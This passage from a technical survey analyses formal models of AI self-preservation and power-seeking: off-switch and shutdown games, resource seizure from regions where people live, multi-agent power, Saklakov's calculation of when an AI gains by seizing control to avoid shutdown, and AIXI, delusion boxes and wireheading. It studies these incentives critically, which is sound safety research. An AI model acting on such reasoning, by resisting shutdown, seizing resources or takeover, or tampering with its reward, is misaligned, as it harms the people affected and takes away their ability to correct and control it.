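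We can use the File Deletion Game to distinguish acting without asking from disabling the off switch if we let the human stop the code just after it starts, at no cost. Suppose the assistant asks about modern code, runs legacy code without asking, and leaves the switch alone. If the human knows this policy, she can infer that code run without a question is legacy. She lets it run on version 1.0 and stops it on version 2.0, which raises the expected payoff from 7/4 to 2. The assistant still has a reason to act without asking, but disabling the switch would lower the expected payoff.

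If she doesn't make that inference, she stops the legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and lets it run on version 2.0, where it fails. The expected payoff falls to 1. Disabling the switch would restore it to 7/4, so the assistant has a reason to take control from her for her own benefit.

An assistant that resists shutdown against the human's interest must have something wrong with its beliefs or payoff. It may have unreasonable initial probabilities, as Neth fears, or a mistaken reward function, as in Carey's example. Garber and colleagues add that even the payoff function that best fits a person's choices may leave out some of what she cares about. For instance, she might value being asked even when her answer makes the outcome worse.

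The human may not be able to tell these cases apart when they happen, because an assistant with a sign error also calculates that ignoring her is best for her. This is a good reason to want assistants that accept shutdown even when their own estimates favour continuing. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a design that ranks deference above the task reward in the partially observable game.

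## When does it pay to acquire resources, alone and among other agents?

In the POWER theorems, a state has no parts that an agent could own or use up. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources in its model. The paper responds to critics who expected a powerful machine to leave people alone, either because resources are plentiful elsewhere or because the machine would gain more from trade than from force.

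### A world made of regions

Their universe consists of a fixed number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and picks an action for each one. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions are available there, and each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be fuel, matter or a technology for turning one thing into another. The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for the final state of each region, and the agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest utility.

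An agent is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region has the same utility. Suppose people live in such a region. The agent acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose that resources from the region would make possible a plan elsewhere with a utility of $U(b)$. Suppose also that the agent can collect them through what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in the region that uses only resources the rest of the plan leaves idle, returns all of them at every step, and produces something extra. Then

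$$U(b) > u \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.}$$

The result holds because the plan and the cheap lunch together yield more than $u$ outside the region, and the agent is indifferent to the region, so it loses nothing there. A strategy that takes nothing from the region yields at most $u$ outside it, so it can't be optimal. If the extra resources are useless, taking them still does no harm, so at least one optimal strategy takes them, though others may not.

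The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in utility by $\Delta$, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region when $U(b) > u + \Delta$.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though it may weight bits differently by region.

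Consider a workshop with three 0s, where each 1 would be worth 1, and a village with three 1s, each worth $w$. If the agent leaves the village alone, it can burn one workshop bit to flip another, so $u = 1$. If it burns all three village bits, it can flip all three workshop bits and get 3. Burning one village bit gets it 2 in the workshop, because it can use that energy to flip one bit, then burn another to flip the third. The totals are

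$$\text{burn none: } 1 + 3w, \qquad \text{burn one: } 2 + 2w, \qquad \text{burn three: } 3$$

and burning two is never better than burning one. The agent therefore burns the whole village if $w$ is below 1/2, burns exactly one bit if $w$ is between 1/2 and 1, and leaves the village alone if $w$ is above 1. The theorem, with $\Delta = 3w$, guarantees only that it takes something when $w$ is below 2/3.

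As this example shows, the general theorem implies only that the agent takes some resources, though it is usually summarized more strongly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". They do prove something close to this for the Bit Universe, where an agent that is indifferent to a region burns all the region's bits, or all but one, if there are enough 0s elsewhere. It does so because every extra unit of energy stays useful until there are no 0s left to flip.

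An agent may still interfere with a region it cares about. If the village contained 0s that its inhabitants liked, an agent with any positive $w$ would flip or burn all of those 0s except perhaps one.

### What the theorem assumes about cost

The formal definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to return all the resources it uses, so it excludes investments that return them only later. This rules out Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example of solar panels, which take energy to build and generate at least as much later. The proof could probably be extended to such investments, provided the agent could spare the resources in the meantime.

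The agent also loses nothing by taking longer, since only the final state counts. It isn't located in any region, so nothing that happens in one can damage it. The inhabitants appear only as part of a fixed rule for how their region responds, and the agent knows that rule in advance.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent might leave people alone if taking their resources would use up more than it gained. They find this implausible for Earth, where a square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. They also argue that the greater resources of the asteroid belt would not be enough to make the agent spare Earth, because it could take both. This holds in a model where the agent can act in every region at once. But the figures measure only the benefit of taking Earth's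 energy, and the resources needed to take it depend on what people do to stop the agent.

Tarsney objects that the model relies on particular rules about regions and resources, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. The model also relies on goals that leave the agent exactly indifferent to some region, which almost never happens if the value of every state is an independent draw from a continuous range. The theorem is most informative about agents with narrow goals, such as making paperclips, and it doesn't establish how many goals are narrow.

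### When more money adds little power

Applying POWER to money or influence requires showing that having them makes more outcomes reachable and that getting them doesn't close off too many others. Tarsney makes part of this connection. A resource that helped an agent achieve whatever it tried to do would give it more power in his strongest sense, but he grants that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

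Even if money buys options, each further option may add little. Suppose every extra coin lets a robot reach one more lasting outcome, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With $n$ outcomes available, the best one is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the second outcome adds 1/6 while the tenth adds only 1/110. If the robot has to acquire its coins before it learns its goal, and each coin lowers its average reward by 0.02, it stops at six outcomes. If each outcome is instead worth 1 with a probability of 5 per cent and 0 otherwise, it stops at 18 outcomes.

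In his thesis, Turner speculates that patient optimal agents seek nearly all available resources. The robot with the coins also seeks more options but stops long before it has bought everything. To reach Turner's conclusion, we would have to assume that further resources keep adding more value than the agent gives up to get them.

### Power when other players can respond

A single-agent model can't show whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos extended POWER to games in which each player has a private type that determines its goal. The types are drawn from a distribution that every player knows, and the players then act simultaneously.

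Let $\sigma$ be the strategies of all the players, and $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone except player $i$. If player $i$ has type $t_i$ and takes action $a_i$, write its expected reward as $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$. Its multi-agent POWER is

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best response to the others, averaged over the goals it might have. It depends on what the others do, but not on what the player does. Someone working on a team project has the most POWER if her colleagues do whatever she wants, and the least if they sabotage her.

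Stavrianos's theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. It states that

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \;\geq\; c$$

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. To see why, note that a player's best response earns at least as much as its actual strategy, and that the actual earnings add up to $c$. The totals can match only if every player is already making a best response, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

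Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the choices match and Ben wins 1 if they differ, so $c = 1$. Each has only one possible goal, so there is no averaging over types.

| Ann's chance of heads | Ben's chance of heads | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

When Ann favours heads and Ben plays heads and tails equally often, Ben could win 80 per cent of the time by always choosing tails. If Ann starts playing evenly too, her POWER stays at 0.5 while Ben's falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Stavrianos attributes the drop to Ben losing the chance to profit from Ann's mistakes, and suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter.

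The theorem fixes total POWER at equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that each improvement in a player's strategy on the way there reduces the total. If Ann keeps her habit and Ben starts to exploit it, his winnings rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but total POWER also rises, from 1.3 to 1.8, because Ben is now so predictable that Ann could win every time.

A constant-sum game also assumes complete conflict, since whatever one player gains the others lose. At the other extreme, Tarsney describes friends who like the same pizza toppings and are so deferential that each would accept whatever another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer.

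Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards have a total POWER equal to the sum of what each could get in the best case. This is true when they coordinate on the best outcome, but not at every equilibrium. Suppose two robots are carrying a table, and both receive 2 if they take it to the kitchen, 1 if they take it to the hall and 0 if they pull in different directions. If both pull towards the hall, neither can do better by changing direction alone, so each has a POWER of 1 instead of 2. Agents with the same goal can therefore lack power because they coordinate badly.

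### A human and a faster learner in a maze

Most agents have neither identical nor opposite goals. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents with statistically unrelated goals, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The agents moved around a maze with 31 open cells, which allowed 961 pairs of positions. Each agent's reward for each pair was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

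The human learned first, while the AI moved at random. Harris and simonsdsuo then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and calculated each agent's POWER at every pair of positions. The procedure represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies are effectively fixed. The human's POWER here is what its frozen policy earns once the AI has adapted to it. This can be less than the human would earn with the best response in Stavrianos's definition.

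The correlation between the two agents' POWERs was negative in every version, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default. They also tested forbidding the agents to share a cell.

| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
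| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a cell brought the short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together. Without it, the human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was beside it in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI was further away at a junction, where the AI had more options. Under the rule, an AI in the next cell blocked the human's way, and the human's POWER fell to 0.640 with the AI beside it and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. Both agents now had less POWER when they were close together, so both had a reason to keep their distance.

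Far-sighted agents conflicted more sharply under the rule. The AI's POWER was highest when it was about to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human's POWER was much lower. Evidence of the trapping option appeared fairly suddenly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples that fall far short of a systematic study. Although the agents' goals are called independent, each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, it changes the reward the human gets for being in the same cell. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither one's POWER would depend on the other's position and the correlation would be exactly zero. The experiments therefore show conflict between agents whose unrelated goals concern a shared situation, not between any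 two agents with unrelated goals.

The frozen human matters too. It can't learn to avoid the dead end, make a bargain or punish the AI for blocking it.

### Trade, retaliation and shared goals

Suppose an AI and its neighbour each decide whether to trade with the other or take the other's resources. If both trade, they get 3 each. If one takes and the other trades, the taker gets 5 and the trader gets 0. If both take, they get 1 each. The table shows how the AI's payoffs change with the circumstances.

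| Circumstances | She trades: AI trades / takes | She takes: AI trades / takes | When taking is best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no retaliation | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Always |
| Two takers have a ruinous fight | 3 / 5 | 0 / −2 | Only if she trades |
| A trader who loses her resources retaliates, at a cost of 3 to the AI | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | Only if she takes |
| Both value each other's payoff as much as their own | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 | Never |

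The single meeting without retaliation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it becomes Hawk-Dove if fighting is ruinous, by the standard definitions in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024). If retaliation lowers the AI's payoff by more than 2, trading becomes the AI's best response to a trader.

Partly shared goals can also make trading the better choice. If the AI values her payoff at $w$ times its own, trading is better against a taker when $w$ is above 1/4 and against a trader when $w$ is above 2/3. In simulations, Harris and simonsdsuo similarly found that making agents' final goals more similar made them agree more about which positions were valuable. On a 3-by-3 grid in the same series of experiments, the correlation between the agents' POWERs rose from about −0.5 to zero when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2, although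 that threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and independent goals.

When the AI and its neighbour meet repeatedly, the AI's better choice depends on how patient it is. Suppose the neighbour trades every day until the AI takes something, after which both take every day. Trading every day is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ to the AI, while taking from the first day is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so trading is better when $\gamma$ is above 1/2. Patience therefore makes the AI less willing to take here, although it made the coffee robot more willing to cut the wire.

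Whether an agent gains more from trade or force depends on whether the other side can still respond afterwards. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents will trade only while it brings them more than force would. They expect force to bring more if an AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A single seizure could then end all retaliation, and a patient agent would benefit from it for longer.

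Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI should be willing to pay for such a seizure. The AI earns $r$ per step, and people shut it down with probability $p$ at each step. Seizing control has a one-time cost of $C$ and removes the risk for good. It is worthwhile when

$$C < \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

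This is the coffee robot's calculation, except that cutting the wire now loses the AI some reward. With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 48.7. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown.

Saklakov assumes that the seizure always succeeds and that the AI receives just as much reward afterwards. If a failed attempt instead leads to permanent shutdown, seizure is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 51 per cent, even if the attempt reduces the AI's reward in no other way. If the attempt is sure to succeed but the AI loses the people who maintain its power supply, it must keep more than about 51 per cent of its former reward. An 80 per cent chance of keeping 60 per cent of the reward is not enough, because the AI would expect only 48 per cent.

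Saklakov also argues that if the AI loses nothing by seizing control and both sides know this, peace is unstable because people have a reason to shut it down first. But in his formula, the threat of shutdown creates the AI's incentive. If $p$ is 0, the right-hand side becomes $-r$, so the AI would lose by seizing control even if $C$ were 0. A believable promise never to shut the AI down would remove this motive, but it would also leave people unprotected from an AI that has some other reason to harm them.

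Saklakov's proofs don't cover several AIs, which might compete with one another or cooperate against people. Other agents could make taking less attractive by punishing it on behalf of a neighbour too weak to retaliate. They could also help the AI take the resources in return for a share, and the AI would still prefer taking to trading as long as it kept more than 3 of the 5.

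## Does an agent that is part of its world still protect itself?

In the models so far, nothing that happens in the world can break the procedure that chooses the agent's actions. The same is true of AIXI, the idealised agent from the first section, and many attempts to describe an agent that is part of its world start by modifying AIXI.

### What AIXI can and cannot predict

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. It sends actions $a$ to an environment and receives percepts $e$, each of which contains an observation and a reward $r$. At step $k$, with a planning horizon of $m$, it chooses

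$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum covers every program $q$ that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI looks ahead to the horizon, averaging over the percepts it might receive and choosing the best action at each step.

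AIXI can't represent its own destruction as a physical event. Its hypotheses about the world are computable programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Its formula also assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever has happened before. In AIXI's hypotheses, a falling anvil can change what AIXI sees but not how it chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore predicted that AIXI and its computable approximation would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*).

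Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, doubts that a person could keep AIXI safe from harm just by lowering its reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. AIXI would learn to avoid what the person considers dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar hazards. Small, temporary penalties might not stop it from jumping off a cliff to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. It might also work out that the penalties stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them.

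An Alignment Forum post also mentions a possible patch, which changes how AIXI treats past actions that it would not have chosen. The patched agent works out what it would have done and assumes it did that. If engineers harmlessly interfere with its hardware while it watches its own arm, it sees the arm do something other than what it assumes it chose. It can then infer that physical events sometimes override its choices, and that an anvil would override them permanently. It would therefore avoid the anvil without representing itself as a computation in the world. However, the argument assumes that the agent approximates AIXI very well and that some careful tampering has happened beforehand.

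### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses do include worlds that stop sending percepts. A program can run for ever without producing its next output, and no algorithm can identify every program that will do this, so AIXI has to keep such programs on its list. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. A set of predictions with this kind of gap is a semimeasure, and the size of the gap is the semimeasure loss:

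$$L(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability of percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this gap as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose a new action, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

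This only partly answers Bensinger. A program can stop whenever AIXI drops an anvil on itself, so AIXI can associate anvils with the end of its percepts. But in a comment on his article, Bensinger describes such a program as a prediction that everything ends, which is different from a prediction that the world continues without AIXI. He also argues that AIXI would give these programs little weight. If the percepts have never stopped before, a program that reproduces them and then stops is longer than the simplest program that reproduces them and continues.

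Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent death state with a reward of 0. If such a state is added to an environment with missing probability, and the agent enters it with exactly the probability that was missing, every policy has the same value in both environments. This is because a missing percept and a reward of 0 both contribute nothing to the expected reward. The coffee robot's off state, where it earned nothing for ever, is such a state.

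The agent therefore acts as though death were worth 0, although nobody chose that number. Martin and colleagues show that if rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, an agent that knows its true environment will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action when one is available.

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.3 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Staying alive is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the agent receives −0.7 per step.

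| Rewards | Value of staying alive | Value of dying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per step, percepts stop at death | 3 | 0 | Stay alive |
| −0.7 per step, percepts stop at death | −7 | 0 | Die |
| −0.7 per step, death state also shifted, to −1 per step | −7 | −10 | Stay alive |

In an ordinary MDP, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, including policies that lead to the death state, so the ranking doesn't change. But if the percepts stop at a random time $T$, the agent receives the extra $c$ only while it is alive:

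$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t\Big]$$

A negative $c$ therefore counts most against the policies that keep the agent alive longest.

The reversal is real, but it happens because the goal has changed. Moving the rewards while death stays at 0 changes how the agent compares living with dying. The danger is that a designer might choose a reward range for convenience without noticing that this also sets the value of death. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the same effect deliberately, to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they note that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

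The theorem about avoiding death covers only certain and immediate death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which death is only a risk. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the risky action gave a reward above 3, the agent would do better to take it every time, even though all its rewards are positive.

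### Why surviving a risk looks like safety

AIXI doesn't know its true environment and has to learn about it from its percepts, but it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the probabilities of the possible percepts are scaled up until they add up to 1. If the agent survives a step on which the risky environment had a semimeasure loss of $L$, then

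$$\frac{\text{weight of risky}}{\text{weight of safe}}\;\longrightarrow\;(1-L)\times\frac{\text{weight of risky}}{\text{weight of safe}}$$

This ratio can never rise, because the only event that would count in favour of the risky version is the agent's death, after which the agent stops learning.

The coffee robot from the first section does best to cut the wire when it thinks its switch is equally likely to be live or dead. If it can't reach the wire for the first 13 minutes and nobody happens to press the switch in that time, its probability that the switch is live falls to about 20 per cent, and leaving the wire alone becomes slightly better than cutting it. If the switch is in fact live, the risk is the same as it was at the start, but the robot no longer thinks it worth removing.

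Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the history it experiences, even when the environment is risky. This limit matters less than the gradual change in belief, because at a constant risk of 10 per cent per step, only about one agent in ten survives 22 steps, and none survives for ever.

The cliff example is an exception. At each step, AIXI can stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff and die. It never jumps if it thinks the jump is deadly enough, and on safe ground the risky world has no semimeasure loss. AIXI then gets the same percepts as it would in a world where jumping is harmless, so it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving. It can become certain that it will live forever if it stays on safe ground, while still believing that it would die if it jumped.

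AIXI's belief about the jump therefore still depends on its initial weights. These are partly arbitrary because they depend on the lengths of programs, which vary with the choice of programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice of language makes AIXI misbehave drastically. If the initial weights make it look very unlikely that the jump would be fatal, AIXI may jump, and it will learn nothing from doing so.

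### When missing probability means ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability represents death. A program may fail to make a prediction while the world continues as before. They know of no strong argument that such failures tend to happen when the agent is in danger.

Their alternative is to treat the gap as ignorance. The agent considers every probability distribution that could result from filling the gap and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across those distributions. This worst-case value is a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill the gap is with a reward of 0 forever, so each policy keeps the value it had under the death interpretation.

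The two interpretations differ when rewards are negative. In the example with the steady reward of 0.3, suppose possible rewards range from 0 to 1. After the shift they range from −1 to 0 and the steady reward becomes −0.7, so the worst way to fill the gap is with −1 forever. Ending the percepts is then worth −10 and continuing is worth −7, so the agent continues. More generally, each way of filling the gap gives probabilities that add up to 1, so adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the reward-range reversal disappears.

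But pessimism about the gap doesn't always make the agent more careful. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 at every step. Even if the agent assumes this worst case, the risky action is never worse than the safe one.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
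| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Remaining probabilities scaled up to 1 | 1 | 2 | Risky |

In the last row, normalisation ignores the programs that have stopped making predictions, so the agent treats the risky action as if it guaranteed a reward of 2.

Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't in itself justify judging by the worst case. They also define a version of AIXI that assigns a utility directly to every history, including histories that end. With this version, a designer who accepts the death interpretation could give death any value instead of the default of 0.

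So the result that AIXI avoids death depends on how we interpret the missing probability and which rewards we allow. Under the death interpretation, the sign of the agent's rewards determines whether it seeks or avoids certain death. Under the pessimistic interpretation, this depends on how its usual reward compares with the lowest possible one.

### When the agent's own actions are part of the prediction

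AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world and predicts only its percepts. The most direct way to make it part of the world is to have it predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence generated by the same laws. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats its actions as evidence about which world it is in, since some worlds make those actions more likely than others.

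Wyeth and Hutter test the prediction method on a simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably assigns high probability to the next reward matching its action. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of matching rewards falls to 0, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

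AIXI's decisions are harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter know of no useful guarantee about which actions it will take. Their proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. The sequences that cause the failure can't be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. It is still unknown whether the agent learns to act well in ordinary environments.

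These results concern prediction, so anything they imply about incentives is an inference. An agent that can fail to learn that pressing 1 produces a reward of 1 might also fail to learn that pressing a certain button destroys it. That would make it bad at protecting itself, but it would still have a reason to do so.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that normalisation solves the problem for deterministic environments. Whatever the agent does, it eventually predicts the next percept correctly, as long as percepts keep arriving. But normalisation removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the agent would have to represent death another way, such as an explicit state with its own reward.

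### Protecting the reward signal

An agent that protects itself may still not protect what its designers care about. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. They support their conclusions with arguments, most of which are less rigorous than proofs.

An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If it thinks the box exists with probability $P$, and it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it, it will start using the box at the latest when

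$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.3, the threshold is about 59 per cent. A coffee robot with such a box would no longer need to carry coffee.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, although an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. In their central case, the only possible programs are the original and a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original program can always get a reward of 1 from the box, so an optimal agent receives 1 exactly when its program is intact. It therefore behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

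This equivalence depends on what happens after the program changes. If the replacement program also set the reward to 1, the original would have no reason to prevent the change. So the reward-seeker protects its code only to keep its reward signal high, and the designers' intended task does not affect its decision.

The box affects agents with other goals differently:

- **A goal-seeker**, whose goal is defined by what it observes, may also use the box to show itself success. But this hides the real world from it, so it may first look for somewhere safe to use the box, or achieve the goal in reality if that isn't too dangerous.
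- **A prediction-seeker**, which is rewarded for predicting its inputs correctly, can use the box to make them perfectly predictable. It then can't see threats coming, so it has to accept some prediction errors if it wants to live longer.
- **A knowledge-seeker**, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, gains nothing from the box in the long run, because false inputs tell it nothing about the real world. It still needs to survive in order to learn, but survival alone isn't enough to achieve its goal.

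Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker might be the most suitable design for general AI. That doesn't follow from their argument, because an agent that investigates the real world may not serve anyone else's purposes.

Caution can also keep an agent from finding out whether a danger is real, as with AIXI at the cliff. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. Once an agent that cares only about survival thinks this world is likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

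Another response is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward signal without doing the intended task. A coffee robot with such a goal would gain nothing from a false signal, since its model would still show people without coffee. It would have a reason to survive only while it could help them get coffee. This depends on the model being accurate. In the article's example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair.

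### Agents that the world itself computes

As the first section noted, an agent that can predict its own choice has trouble comparing it with the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the result of each choice. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its first half is false. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that with enough time the agent will prove that statement and so take the $5. The same reasoning could make an agent stay under a falling anvil, if staying replaces the $5 and stepping away replaces the $10.

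Ordinary AIXI's environments can't contain anything as powerful as AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) addresses this limit with reflective AIXI, in which both the agent and its possible environments have access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs with access to the oracle will do.

Such questions can lead to contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. An environment can then include other reflective agents, which MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes as a "non-distinguished part" of it, meaning the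 model gives them no special status.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops this approach further. In repeated games with known rules, agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule converge to approximate equilibria, and agents using a modified method do so when the rules are unknown. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Agents can therefore model themselves and one another without contradiction, but whether their best policies include self-protection still depends on the payoffs, as it did for the trading agents in the previous section. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but add that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own intelligence.

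Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go much further by having the environment run the agent's program as well as store it. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and let $\rho$ be the probabilities with which the world changes. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

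where $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this has no "max" at later steps, because the world computes everything the agent does. The only choice is which program to start with, up to some maximum length, and the programmers make it. An anvil that crushes the agent is now just one more way for the world to change.

Their main example takes place in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent is a block of cells, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the block, its "heart", remains intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting program is the one that protects it for longest. The agent protects itself here because its utility function explicitly rewards the survival of part of it.

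Orseau and Ring also consider a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. The best starting program might then last a long time to make more live cells, or it might immediately turn into a spreading pattern that preserves nothing we would recognise as the agent. The framework allows for both and doesn't show that one is generally better. It also leaves open which part of the world is the agent, since the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world may disappear soon after the start. Unless that is settled, it is unclear what self-preservation would mean.

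Once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is a possible world that gives that particular agent 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. An agent with that reward function in such a world would do better to replace its program than to protect it, if the world let it. (The next section covers deliberate changes to an agent's goals and policy.)

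In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine joint prediction with reflective oracles. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent initially gives some probability to the true universe, its predictions converge to the correct ones. In games, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

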